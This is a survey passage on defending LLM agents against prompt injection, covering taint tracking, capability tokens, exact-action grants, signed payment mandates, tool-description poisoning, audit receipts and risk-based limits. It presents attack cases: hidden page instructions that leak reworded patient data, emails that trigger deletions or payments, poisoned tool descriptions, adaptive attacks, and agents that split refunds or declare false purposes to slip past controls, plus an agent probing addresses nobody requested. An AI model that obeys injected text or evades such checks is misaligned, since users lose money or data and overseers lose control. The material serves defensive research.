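An agent can pass on information without repeating any of the original words. PACE can detect a secret after some mechanical changes, such as a standard re-encoding, but its matching doesn't cover paraphrases, translations or text broken into fragments. FIDES attaches labels that follow the data through the second model, so it doesn't depend on matching the words. The drawback is that every summary of an untrusted email is labelled untrusted, even if none of the attacker's text affected it.

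*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system that looks for rewritten text by comparing meanings. In one example, a web page contains a hidden instruction to include a patient's confidential details, reworded, in a research memo. NeuroTaint first looks for exact or partial copies. It then converts the source and the memo into lists of numbers that represent their meanings and measures how similar they are. It also compares small chunks of the source with the memo, because one hidden sentence has little effect on the overall meaning of a long page.

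NeuroTaint examines a record of the agent's work after the run, so it can't block the memo. It can show an investigator which page the details came from, and a company could use that finding to change its policy.

NeuroTaint's labels can also last from one session to the next. When an agent saves text to its memory, NeuroTaint stores the label with the text and restores it when the agent retrieves the text. A preventive control could use the same technique to keep a saved summary of the merger plan marked as secret.

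Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own. In half of them, information from a source reached or influenced a later action. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 cases, and 10 of its 13 misses were among the 85 cases that involved rewritten text. It also raised false alarms in 16 of the other 200 scenarios. An after-the-fact auditor can tolerate that rate, but a control that blocked calls on the same evidence would have stopped 8% of the harmless scenarios.

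The researchers report much worse results for a version of FIDES, which found 108 of the 200 cases. They used it as a detector that mainly checks for a path between a labelled source and an action. FIDES was designed to keep untrusted text away from the planning model, so this comparison doesn't measure how many attacks FIDES would prevent.

### Influence without copying

Outside text can also determine what the agent does without appearing in any argument. Suppose a user mentions a folder called Forecasts, and an email then persuades the agent to delete it. The folder's name came from the user, so a check on the argument's origin passes. Fan and colleagues state that PACT doesn't cover attacks in which the agent chooses a dangerous tool but fills in only trusted values.

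When NeuroTaint finds no copied or rewritten text, it replaces the outside text, such as an email, with a neutral placeholder and has a language model judge whether the agent would still have made the call. If the model judges that it would not have, NeuroTaint reports that the outside text influenced the decision. It found 37 of 40 such cases in the researchers' benchmark. However, the agent is not rerun with the placeholder, so the result rests on the model's judgement, and the confidence score is the model's own estimate.

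FIDES can prevent this kind of influence before a call runs, as long as the planning model never reads the email. Once the planning model receives even a yes-or-no answer based on the email, the email can affect which tool comes next. Secret data can leak in the same way. An observer who sees whether the agent booked a meeting may learn something about a private message, even if the booking contains none of its text. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block most calls with public effects once the agent had read anything secret.

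### A missing or wrong first label

All these systems depend on the label that data receives when it enters. If that label is wrong, a system can track the data perfectly and still make the wrong decision.

A missing label does less damage if the system treats unlabelled data as untrusted. PACT, for example, treats web pages, files and messages as external by default. The usual drawback is a blocked task. Labelling an attacker's data as trusted is more dangerous because the final check may then approve the attack. Agent-Sentry classifies an email program's contact list as trusted, which is reasonable if only the user can edit it. But if the program automatically adds everyone who emails the user, an attacker can get onto the list by sending one message.

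Automatic labelling isn't yet reliable enough to settle these questions. In tests on 20 real tools, PACT identified the correct role for 87.1% of arguments and the correct origin for 77.4% of values. Some roles are also ambiguous, since an argument called `query` might contain harmless search words in one tool and a command that changes a database in another.

More detailed labels can help. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so a system could label the address as trusted and the body of the email as untrusted. Authentication would establish which account or domain sent the message, but not whether its contents are true.

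### Tasks that depend on outside content

In AgentDojo's bill-paying task, the user wants to pay an account whose number appears only in a file. The rule that blocked the payment to account 4471 would block this payment too. FIDES's policies blocked many banking tasks of this kind. Costa and colleagues classify about 44% of the banking tasks, 43% of the Slack tasks and 5% of the office tasks as ones where the agent has to see data before deciding what to do.

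Sequeira and Iqbal argue that these benchmarks exaggerate the problem, because a realistic user would normally provide at least one of the sensitive details, such as the recipient's account number. If they are right, strict rules about where data came from would interrupt less work in practice than on AgentDojo.

When a user leaves the details to the file, Agent-Sentry's judge checks how the account number appears in it. The judge should allow a number that is an ordinary part of the bill and block one that comes with an instruction such as "use this account instead". A forged bill that looks genuine can still pass, as one did in the attacks on TraceGrant.

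PACT's most detailed type of contract allows an exception when a trusted procedure approves a value. The exception applies to a particular failed requirement and role, and the value's recorded origins stay the same. For example, a company could check the account number on a bill against its supplier register and, if it matches, allow the payment even though the number came from an outside file. Someone would still need to confirm the account on a new supplier's first bill.

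## Tracking who authorised an action and which tool carries it out

A supplier register can confirm that an account number belongs to a plumber, but not that anyone authorised the agent to pay him. To check that, the enforcement point needs a record of who gave authority to whom, from the person who made the request to the tool that makes the payment. It should also check that the tool is the one the company approved.

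### Two graphs for one decision

Surapani and colleagues sort the parties into five layers: the user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents and the tools. They keep two separate graphs. The authority graph records who passed permission to whom. The information graph, like labels on data, records where content came from and where it can go. A tool such as an inbox belongs in both, because the agent needs permission to read it and the emails in it may come from strangers.

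The enforcement point needs both graphs for each tool call. Suppose three requests each lead an office agent to propose the same payment of 240 EUR:

| Request | Authority graph | Information graph | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finance manager asks the agent to pay the plumber | The manager may spend the money | The account number came from the manager | The payment runs |
| An intern asks the agent to pay the plumber | The intern may not spend the money | The account number came from the intern | The enforcement point blocks it |
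| The finance manager asks for a summary of new mail, and one email asks for a payment | The manager may spend the money | The idea of paying came from a stranger's email | The enforcement point blocks it |

The agent is a confused deputy in the intern's case, even though nobody attacked it, just as it is when it follows an injected instruction. It holds the company's bank login, so it can make a payment no matter who asks.

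One remedy is a capability token, an unforgeable credential that permits a specific action on a specific resource. The permission then comes with the request instead of with the agent's identity. The intern's request would produce no token for payments, so the agent couldn't pay on the intern's behalf, even if it could for the manager.

### Why delegated authority should only shrink

If an agent could give a sub-agent more authority than it had itself, it could escape any limit by starting a sub-agent and having it do the work. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, present a system that rules this out. When a parent agent passes on a token, the child's token must satisfy five conditions:

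```
action' = action        resource' = resource
calls'  ≤ calls         expiry'   ≤ expiry
depth'  < depth
```

The marked values belong to the child, and depth is the number of handovers still allowed. For example, a supervisor might hold a token that allows three searches of the customer database and two handovers, and expires at 10:05. The token it gives a worker can allow at most three searches of the same database and one further handover, and must expire by 10:05. Every later token must meet the same conditions, so no agent further down the chain can exceed the supervisor's limits.

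Each token also belongs to one session and one line of agents. A worker can ask an unrelated agent for help, but that agent can't use the worker's token.

The five conditions leave two gaps. They compare each child with its parent but don't limit the children's total, so a supervisor with three searches could give three to each of two workers unless the software also subtracts each allocation from the supervisor's remaining searches, as in Ye and Tan's budgets. The conditions also require the resource to stay the same, so a supervisor with access to the whole database can't follow the principle of least privilege by passing on access to a single customer's record.

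### How AgentCap issues and checks a token

AgentCap separates the component that issues tokens from the gateway that checks them. In the paper's banking policy, an agent that wants to send money gets a token only if all of these conditions hold:

1. AgentCap has not sandboxed the agent for earlier behaviour.
2. The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. The recipient appears in trusted material, such as the user's request.
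4. The agent declares a permitted purpose, which here means paying a bill or sending a payment.
5. The agent's trust score is at least 0.8.
6. The agent already has a valid token for checking the balance.
7. The new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination with others from the same session.

The policy engine then signs a token that lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The token names the agent, the session, the action, the resource and the declared purpose. Before the gateway forwards the call to the tool, it checks the signature, the expiry time, whether any calls remain and whether anyone has revoked the token. It also checks that the agent, action and resource match those named in the token. For a delegated token, it repeats the checks at every step of the chain, back to the token that the policy engine signed. Revoking one token therefore disables every token derived from it.

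The fourth condition is weaker than it looks, because the model supplies the purpose. An agent under an attacker's influence can falsely declare that it is paying a bill. The declaration ties the token to one purpose but doesn't show that the purpose is genuine, so the check on the recipient matters more.

The trust score can also block legitimate work. By default it starts at 0.8. Each denial or other anomaly multiplies it by 0.7, while a normal result closes 1% of the gap to 1. Three anomalies in a row reduce it to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses its write permissions after the second and goes into a sandbox after the third. A single mistaken denial would therefore put the agent below the 0.8 it needs to send money, and it would need 79 normal results to recover. An attacker who couldn't steal anything might still stop the agent from working by provoking a few denials.

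### What the AgentCap tests show

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of attacks hidden in tool results.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Utility under attack without AgentCap | Utility under attack with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
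| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

Without attacks, AgentCap reduced utility by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Some of the remaining attacks targeted only the agent's written answer. Others used an unlabelled data field or an argument that the policy didn't protect.

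Each figure comes from a single run. With GPT-4o, agents completed 78.35% of ordinary tasks under AgentCap and 68.04% under Progent, but the comparison is uneven. The researchers wrote AgentCap's AgentDojo policies by hand from the tools' descriptions and the benchmark's own tasks, then froze them before testing, whereas a model wrote Progent's policies during each task.

The benchmark results also don't show how much the tokens contributed, because AgentCap checks where arguments came from as well. The researchers tested delegation in small scenarios they built themselves, and AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session. Checking a chain of three handovers took about 0.15 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

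### Binding an approval to one exact action

An AgentCap token names an action and a resource, but not the recipient or the amount. AgentCap checks the recipient before it issues the token, and the token expires within seconds, which leaves little time for the call to change. But a manager's approval may wait for hours, and in that time the agent could revise the payment, somebody could change the policy, or the account could run low.

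Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, specify an approval that covers one exact action and works once. Their example is a transfer of USDC, a digital currency:

1. Request. A treasury department authorises a transfer of at most 10,000 USDC to a recipient called `beneficiary-alice`.
2. Exact action. The software fills in every detail: 7,500 USDC, Alice's account, the payment network and a maximum fee of 25. It then computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any of these details changes.
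3. Decision. Two policies must both allow the transfer. The organisation's root policy sets a maximum of 10,000 and the operational policy sets one of 9,000. The operational policy can add restrictions but can't remove any. The software also needs current evidence that Alice is an approved recipient, that the account has enough money and that enough people have approved the transfer.
4. Grant. A separate step creates an execution grant, which is a credential for the action with that fingerprint.
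5. Use. When the agent presents the grant, the software repeats the checks, marks the grant as used and makes the transfer.

If the agent changes the recipient to `beneficiary-bob` after the approval, the fingerprint no longer matches and the grant stops working. The grant also stops working if the approval expires or the policy changes. The software has to carry out the last step as one indivisible operation, so that two simultaneous requests can't both use the grant.

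The basic version requires the recorded context to be unchanged when the agent uses the grant, and in the example that context includes the account's balance. An unrelated payment of 50 USDC would change the balance and void the grant, even if the account still had enough money for the transfer to Alice. On a busy account, staff might have to approve the same transfer several times.

Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested a small implementation of this one kind of transfer. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. The grants were in one program's memory, where it is fairly easy to make a step indivisible. This would probably be harder if the money were at a bank that runs its own software.

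An execution grant also can't correct a bad approval. If a manager approves sending a contract to the wrong Dana, the grant ensures that the contract goes to that person.

### Signed mandates for payments

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to let shops and payment companies verify what a user has authorised an agent to buy. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two signed documents. A Checkout Mandate authorises the purchase of particular goods, and a Payment Mandate authorises payment for them.

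The merchant first signs the checkout, which contains the items and the price. In one example from AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the checkout is for an adult Holland Lop rabbit at $150. The next step depends on whether the user is present.

- User present. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary code instead of a language model. The user sees the rabbit and the price there and approves the mandates, which are then "closed", meaning that they apply to this purchase only.
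- User absent. The user has already approved "open" mandates, which set limits such as a budget and include the agent's public key. Once the agent finds a rabbit within the limits, it signs the closed mandates with its own private key and presents them together with the open ones.

Each party then has something different to check:

| Party | What it receives | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The Checkout Mandate | The signatures, that the approved checkout is the one the merchant signed, and any limits on the purchase |
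| Credential provider, a role that a bank could fill, and sometimes the card network | The Payment Mandate | The signatures and any limits on the payment, before releasing a payment credential |
| The merchant's payment processor | The payment credential | That the credential covers this checkout |

Both mandates contain a fingerprint of the merchant's signed checkout. If the agent swapped the rabbit for a $900 parrot after the user approved it, the fingerprints would no longer match. All these checks must run in deterministic code, even if the merchant uses a language model to talk to customers.

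The signature doesn't always come from the user. The merchant may instead rely on a list of trusted agent providers, and so depend on the provider to have obtained the user's consent.

AP2 also relies on the agent to follow one important rule. The agent must not present an open mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected, which is meant to stop it from using one mandate for several purchases. But the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. The credential provider would be better placed to enforce this rule, because a merchant that sees only its own sale can't tell whether the agent has used the same mandate in another shop.

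According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), AP2 mainly protects the signed mandates and receipts, while the catalogue entries, tool results and messages that shape them remain unsigned. A false product description could persuade the agent to choose a sick rabbit within the budget, and every signature would still be valid, though a user who was present might notice.

AP2 is still an unfinished standard. Google contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, which will review and develop it further, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Version 0.2 doesn't cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another, so it doesn't yet provide a delegation chain like AgentCap's.

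### Which tool carries out the call

Even with an approved action and a valid chain of authority, the software behind `send_email` may not be the software somebody reviewed. AgentCap requires a tool to be in its catalogue, but a matching name doesn't show that the code is the same. Deployers can use three checks:

- Signed packages. The publisher signs a fingerprint of the software with a private key. Before installing it, the deployer's computer checks the signature and recomputes the fingerprint.
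- Pinned versions. The deployer records the exact version and fingerprint that staff reviewed, and the installer refuses anything else until somebody approves an update.
- Pinned descriptions. The harness stores a fingerprint of the tool's description and list of arguments at the time of approval. If either changes, it withholds the tool until somebody has reviewed the change.

The third check is particular to agents because a language model reads a tool's description as part of its input, whereas in ordinary software the description is documentation. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in the description, for example to copy every message to another address. This is called tool poisoning. In a related attack, called shadowing, one tool's description changes how the agent uses a different tool. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao mention two benchmarks, MCPTox and MCP Security Bench, that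 test such attacks on tools connected through MCP.

A tool's description can also change after approval. A tool that runs on another company's server typically sends its description when the agent connects, so the server can send a harmless description for approval and a poisoned one later. Comparing fingerprints of the two would reveal the change. But if the server started copying messages without changing the description, the comparison would miss it, because the deployer can't inspect or pin the code on that server. Limiting the data the tool receives would still help.

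A signature shows who published the software and that nobody has altered it since, but the software may still be harmful. The publisher may be dishonest or careless, or someone may have stolen its signing key. Pinning the software to an approved version guards against a bad update, but it also keeps any security flaw in that version until somebody installs the fix.

### Checks before an action and records for later

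A signed record can't prevent an action if nobody checks it until the action is over. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) describes a portable certificate that makes the difference between recording and controlling an action explicit. The certificate follows an action through different kinds of agent software, where publishing a file might appear as a shell command, a tool call or a step in a hosted service. It records who requested the action, who approved it, whether the account was a company or personal one, where the data was going and what happened. The "proof" in the title is a bundle of records, not a mathematical proof of the kind that PC2 checks.

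The certificate also classifies how far the approval could actually stop the action:

- `pre_execution_gate`: the governance system or an attached control could pause the action before it had any effect.
- `delegated_runtime_control`: another control, close to the agent, made and enforced the decision.
- `runtime_controlled`: the agent's own software ran the action without a firm review beforehand.
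- `observe_only`: the governance system received the evidence after the action or after the agent had abandoned it.

An auditor who saw only "approved" might assume that all four gave the same protection.

Wang tested the system on 96 cases by running 24 scenarios through four kinds of agent software. The system chose the expected response, such as allowing, blocking or asking for approval, in every case, compared with 58.3% for a set of fixed rules. Without the information about destinations and accounts, the system's score fell to 87.5%. Wang hasn't published the scenarios or the exact thresholds, so outsiders can't check whether the test was fair. The system obtained just 51.6% of the expected records from the agents' software, partly because the test deliberately included software that reports only afterwards.

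*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) presents AgentBound, which checks each action before it happens and also keeps a log. The check uses the agent's delegated permissions, its owner's signed rules and a description of the action supplied by the website or service. If these lead to different answers, AgentBound applies the strictest. In the paper's example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Its permissions allow this, but the owner's rules require a review, so the agent has to wait for a person to approve the launch.

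AgentBound then creates a receipt for later audits, containing the action, the separate judgments, the final decision and the exact versions of the permissions and rules that applied. The agent signs the receipt first, then AgentBound's service signs all of it, including the agent's signature, so any later change makes verification fail. An auditor can retrieve version 3 of the owner's rules, run the same decision again and see whether the result is still "review".

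An AgentBound receipt is more useful than an ordinary log entry because an auditor can use it to test the decision instead of trusting it. The auditor can confirm that the rules produced the decision, but not that the rules were sensible. Receipts also can't show an action that bypassed AgentBound, because it would not have generated one. Kaul and colleagues assume that every action passes through the service and that nobody has stolen its signing key. They have not yet reported any test results, and they treat defending against prompt injection as outside the system's scope.

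AgentBound also covers agents that run on a schedule, with no user present to approve their actions. The owner signs a standing delegation, which can't be used directly to perform actions. At the start of each run, the service uses it to create a short-lived credential with the same or narrower limits and attaches the latest version of the owner's rules. If the owner tightens the rules on Monday afternoon, Monday night's run follows the new ones. The receipts record which version applied.

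## Matching the strength of controls to the risk

A signed approval that covers one exact action and works only once suits a payment of 20,000 EUR, but would waste time when an agent is looking up a free slot in a calendar. Deployers therefore have to decide how much control each action needs. Risk estimates can guide that choice, but they are least reliable for the rare, severe harms that call for the strongest controls.

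### The parts of a risk estimate

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the debt they couldn't recover and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this formula to agents:

```
expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach
```

Reversibility is part of severity, so the estimate depends on four things:

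- Likelihood is the chance that the agent takes a harmful action during a task. It grows with the number of steps.
- Severity is the damage that remains after any repair.
- Reversibility is the share of the damage that staff can undo. It depends on noticing the problem in time and then being able to fix it. If staff notice 95% of wrong edits in time and can fix 95% of those, about 90% of the damage is recoverable.
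- Reach, or "blast radius", is the number of records, accounts or euros that an action can affect. It includes permissions that the agent doesn't normally use but an attacker could.

Multiplying the average of each factor can badly understate the risk, because a successful attack can make harmful actions more likely, hide them from staff and give access to more accounts, all at once. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, this method gave an expected loss of $838 per session, while the true average was $1,775. Attacks occurred in 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%.

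A flaw in a shared model can also affect every agent that uses it. In the same simulation, a company with 256 agents needed a buffer of $153 per agent to cover 99% of outcomes if the agents failed independently, and $782 per agent if they shared a model. The researchers chose the simulation's parameters for illustration, so these amounts aren't forecasts for real systems.

### What makes a control stronger

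A deployer can strengthen a control in several ways, which reduce different parts of the risk:

| Change | What it mainly reduces | Example for an agent that pays invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Reach | The agent can use one bank account instead of five |
| Smaller limits | The size of a loss | Each payment is at most 1,000 EUR, and the daily total at most 5,000 EUR |
| Better guarantees | Likelihood | A fixed rule checks the recipient instead of a model judge |
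| Independent checks | Likelihood | A separate program compares the invoice with the purchase order |
| Human approval | Likelihood | A manager approves each payment |
| No permission | The agent's ability to act at all | The agent drafts payments, and staff make them |

These changes can't be ranked in a fixed order of strength, since a manager who approves everything without reading it provides less protection than a low payment limit. Deployers can also make an action easier to reverse, for example by having the bank hold each payment for an hour so that staff have time to cancel a wrong one.

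### Same error rate, different controls

Suppose a company's agent makes 10,000 edits and 200 payments a year, and 0.1% of each go wrong. A wrong edit costs 50 EUR, but staff can recover 90% of that. A wrong payment costs 20,000 EUR, and the company can't get it back. The expected yearly losses are:

```
edits:     10,000 × 0.1% × 50 EUR × 10%  =    50 EUR
payments:     200 × 0.1% × 20,000 EUR    = 4,000 EUR
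```

For the edits, a backup and an occasional look at the log are probably enough. For the payments, a check that stops 95% of errors would reduce the expected loss to 200 EUR, so it is worth buying if it costs less than 3,800 EUR a year.

Without the check, the company has an 18% chance of making at least one wrong payment during the year, which the average loss doesn't show. With the check, the chance is about 1%, but a wrong payment that gets through still costs 20,000 EUR. If the company couldn't survive that loss, it would need a hard limit, such as a cap of 1,000 EUR per payment and another on the total. Staff would then have to handle the 200 large payments. They also make mistakes, so the cap would stop the agent from making large wrong payments but wouldn't prevent all of them.

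The choice of measure also affects whether a company notices rare failures. Since 99.9% of payments are correct, the 99th percentile of the loss per payment is zero, and a company that looked only at this figure would see no problem. Expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst 1% of cases, includes the rare failures. One in ten of the worst 1% of payments is wrong, so the expected shortfall is 2,000 EUR per payment.

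### When prevention is necessary

Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall in a theorem about harm that is both irreversible and beyond what an organisation will tolerate. In their model, the organisation can buy three kinds of control: review, better ways to reverse damage, and prevention, which makes a class of actions structurally impossible. The proof has three steps:

1. With enough review and reversal, the recoverable losses shrink towards zero.
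2. Neither of these controls affects the irreversible losses, so those remain in full.
3. If a catastrophe costs at least θ and happens in a share p of sessions, the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is at least θ × p/0.01, or θ if p is more than 1%.

If this minimum exceeds the organisation's tolerance, no amount of review or reversal can make the agent acceptable, and prevention is necessary. In the paper's example, a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.59% of sessions under the worst attack scenario considered. This means it happens in about 59% of the worst 1% of sessions. The minimum average loss in those sessions is therefore nearly $30,000, while the tolerance is $2,500. A designer can do this calculation before choosing any controls.

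The theorem follows from its assumptions, but the second step assumes most of the conclusion. If only prevention can affect irreversible harm, then only prevention can bring it within tolerance. That assumption is true of controls that act after the harm, but not of a reviewer or program that can stop a payment before it goes out. Suppose the company in the earlier example tolerates an expected shortfall of 1,000 EUR per payment. Without controls the shortfall is 2,000 EUR, so the theorem would require prevention. The check that stops 95% of errors reduces it to 100 EUR without making any payment structurally impossible.

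Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this limitation. If review can block a catastrophic action with probability q, the minimum loss falls to 1 − q times its original size. They describe the strict result as a claim about how a particular system's controls work, not a universal law, so designers have to defend it for each system.

Their simulation provides a more practical argument for hard limits. Review can block catastrophic actions in the simulation, but about 6.6 per 10,000 sessions still get through. At that rate, an agent that handles a million sessions a year would cause around 660 irreversible catastrophes. An imperfect check may be adequate for 200 payments but not for an action that an agent takes a million times.

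### Measuring risk while the agent works

Risk can also build up during a task. For example, an injected log entry might make an agent keep restarting a service. Each restart is allowed, but together they keep the service offline. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that measures this build-up and compares it with two kinds of limit.

Before the task starts, a language model extracts some limits from the user's request, such as an approved recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a maximum of three emails. The other limits come from records of similar tasks. RATION lists the tools those tasks used and sets a threshold for each of three quantities: tool calls, calls that change data or contact an outside party, and tokens. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile, so about one normal task in twenty exceeds it. RATION does not combine the three counts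 into one score.

Ordinary code then checks every call. RATION blocks any call that breaks a limit from the request or uses a tool that isn't on the list. If a call exceeds a threshold, RATION holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider it against the user's request and raises that threshold by half. For example, if similar tasks rarely need more than four calls that change data, RATION holds the fifth and raises the threshold to six, so the call runs if the agent proposes it again. The thresholds are therefore closer to warnings than to hard limits, and they rely on the same model that an attacker may have manipulated. Marín and Chaudhary's ban on loosening limits would rule out raising them.

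RATION performed well in tests with GPT-5.4 on DTap, a benchmark covering 14 fields of work, and with GPT-4.1 on three others:

| Benchmark | Attack success without a defence | Attack success with RATION | Utility without attacks or a defence | Utility without attacks, with RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
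| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

Most of the protection came from the limits in the user's request. On AgentDyn, they reduced attack success from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of tools reduced it to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds reduced it to 1.4%. In DTap's telecoms tasks, adding the thresholds stopped no further attacks. Du and colleagues also found little difference between setting the thresholds at the 80th percentile, the 95th percentile or the maximum.

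RATION can also stop harm that doesn't begin with an attack. In one test, a web page that the user had named was missing. The agent did something unsafe, such as probing addresses nobody had asked for, in 83.3% of runs without a defence and in none with RATION.

When attackers adapted their text to RATION, they succeeded in up to 15.7% of the telecoms tasks, compared with 6.4% for the benchmark's own attacks. All the successful adapted attacks from the two automated methods changed tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trusted. In one case, a false billing rule led the agent to report a bill of $75.89 as $80. Restoring the approved descriptions before each task reduced the attacks' success rate to 1.2%.

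### Pricing each action against a reserve

RATION counts an email and a deleted database the same way, as one call each. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes giving each action a price based on how much it could lose. The system sorts actions into seven classes, each with a safe default:

| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Viewing an order | The action itself |
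| Adding data | Saving an internal note | The action itself |
| Small payment | Issuing a coupon | The action itself |
| Changing data | Updating an address | Record the proposed change without applying it |
| Destructive | Permanently deleting an account | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | A refund above a fixed cap | Draft it for human approval |
| Outside commitment | Emailing a customer | Pass it to a person |

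Actions in the first three classes run without using the reserve, although reading has its own budget. For other actions, the system estimates how much more the action could lose than its safe default, adds a safety margin and compares the total with the remaining reserve. If the reserve is 1,000 EUR, a refund with a total of 400 EUR runs and leaves 600 EUR. A second refund with a total of 700 EUR exceeds the remaining reserve, so the agent can only draft it. The 400 EUR doesn't return to the reserve right away, even if the first refund was correct.

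An agent could exploit these classes by splitting a large refund into several small ones that use no reserve. Chen requires the system to recognise such refunds as one exposure, so the protection depends on how well it does this.

The system guarantees that total losses stay within the total amount reserved, with a probability the company chooses. This holds only if each price covers the loss from its action often enough. For a 95% guarantee over 100 actions, each price has to cover the loss with a probability of 99.95%. Chen sets the safety margin with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound future ones. In its standard form, the method needs about 2,000 comparable cases to support that level. Chen hasn't yet tested on separate data whether the prices cover losses as often as the guarantee requires.

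Chen tested the system on database changes, customer refunds, and recorded retail and airline tasks. The reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, so a company couldn't copy a budget from one kind of work to another. In a live test with a real database, three models caused no losses when the budget was low. But the system refuses many actions at low budgets, and Chen mainly measures how much authority it releases, not how many tasks the agent completes. The models also differed in how often they made new proposals after a refusal, so the same task could need a larger reserve with one model than with another.

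Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent of a bank's capital, because money held in reserve can't make leaked data secret again. This is a fair objection to treating the reserve as compensation, but in Chen's system the reserve also limits how much potential harm the agent can cause before someone has to step in. This limit works well for refunds, where both the harm and the budget are measured in euros. For leaked medical records, somebody would have to put a price on the leak, and a low price would make the action look affordable.

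### When the estimates are weak

A company learns little about a rare harm from a short record. Suppose its agent has made 200 payments without an error. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record can't rule out an error rate of 1.5%, which is 15 times the rate in the earlier example and would raise the expected yearly loss from 4,000 EUR to 60,000 EUR. Attackers make past rates even less informative because they look for methods the record doesn't contain. Nagaraj and Lee call estimating these quantities the central empirical obstacle and don't claim to have solved it.

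Thresholds based on normal work can detect an unusual amount of activity, but they can miss a single payment to the wrong account, which may be all an attacker needs. RATION's thresholds and tool list also give unusual requests the least protection, because when a request fits no known category, the system allows every tool and uses the highest thresholds from any category. Du and colleagues suggest adding measurements for particular fields and using invented requests when there are no past records. Both could help, but somebody still has to anticipate which measurements matter.

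Deployers can often determine what an agent could do without knowing how likely it is to do it. Nagaraj and Lee note that they can read an agent's reach from how the system is set up. For example, a bank account's limit shows how much an agent could lose, and the bank's terms show whether a payment can be recalled. A company can therefore set a hard limit based on the worst loss it could bear, and use estimates of likelihood to choose checks for actions below that limit. A good safety record is a poor reason to raise the limit on irreversible actions, because it is evidence about how likely a loss is, not how large it could be.

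### Human approval in degrees

A company can require people to approve every action an agent takes, approve only the risky ones, or review actions afterwards. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) describes an agent that manages computer settings. It can change test systems freely, but it needs a signed approval to change the live system, and that permission expires after four hours. An approved change reaches only 5% of the live system at first, and the software reverses it if the error rate rises above 0.1%. These limits reduce how much of the system a mistaken approval can affect and make the mistake easier to undo.

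Approval also causes delay. Huang's incident-response agent can isolate a computer under attack without human approval, because the attacker might finish before a person responds. The company gave the agent this freedom after 18 months of more limited use, and the agent loses some of it if its confidence falls below 85%.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), a draft design without test results, also uses confidence to choose a response, from proceeding to asking a person or stopping. But confidence measures only how likely an error is, not how much harm it would do. A 2% chance of sending 20,000 EUR to the wrong account is an expected loss of 400 EUR, while a 40% chance of a clumsy sentence in an unsent draft hardly matters.

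Requiring more approvals doesn't necessarily add protection, because reviewers have limited time and attention. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine, but they examine a smaller share when many actions need review at once. Reviewing the 10,000 edits in the earlier example for one minute each would take about 167 hours and address an expected loss of 50 EUR. Reviewing the 200 payments for five minutes each would take about 17 hours and address an expected loss of 4,000 EUR.

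If the reviewer examines every payment and catches 90% of errors, the expected loss falls to 400 EUR. If the reviewer approves half of the payments unread, it falls only to 2,200 EUR, even though the log contains an approval for every payment. A company could measure how carefully the reviewer checks payments by including a few test requests that a careful reviewer would reject.

The design of the request can reduce the burden on the user. Du and colleagues suggest showing which limit an action exceeded and by how much. They also suggest that a company could raise the threshold from the 95th percentile to the 99th to interrupt people less often. People may consider each request more carefully if they receive fewer, but more unusual actions would then run without anyone seeing them.

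### What official guidance asks for

Bank supervisors have long asked for controls in proportion to risk. According to Nagaraj and Lee, US guidance from 2011 on the use of models in banking calls for closer examination of models behind large, irreversible decisions than of models whose advice staff can easily override. The people who challenge a model need the competence to find flaws, an incentive to look for them and the influence to act on what they find. The same criteria are useful for assessing anyone who approves an agent's actions. For example, a manager who understands the payments but is judged on how quickly invoices go out has little incentive to look for errors.

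Where the EU AI Act looks mainly at a system's purpose, the Australian report by Reid and colleagues begins with who governs the agents that interact:

- Singular governance: one organisation controls all the agents, as in an insurer's internal claims process.
- Federated governance: several organisations use their own agents under shared rules, as in a marketplace.
- Open environments: agents meet on the public internet, with no central authority.

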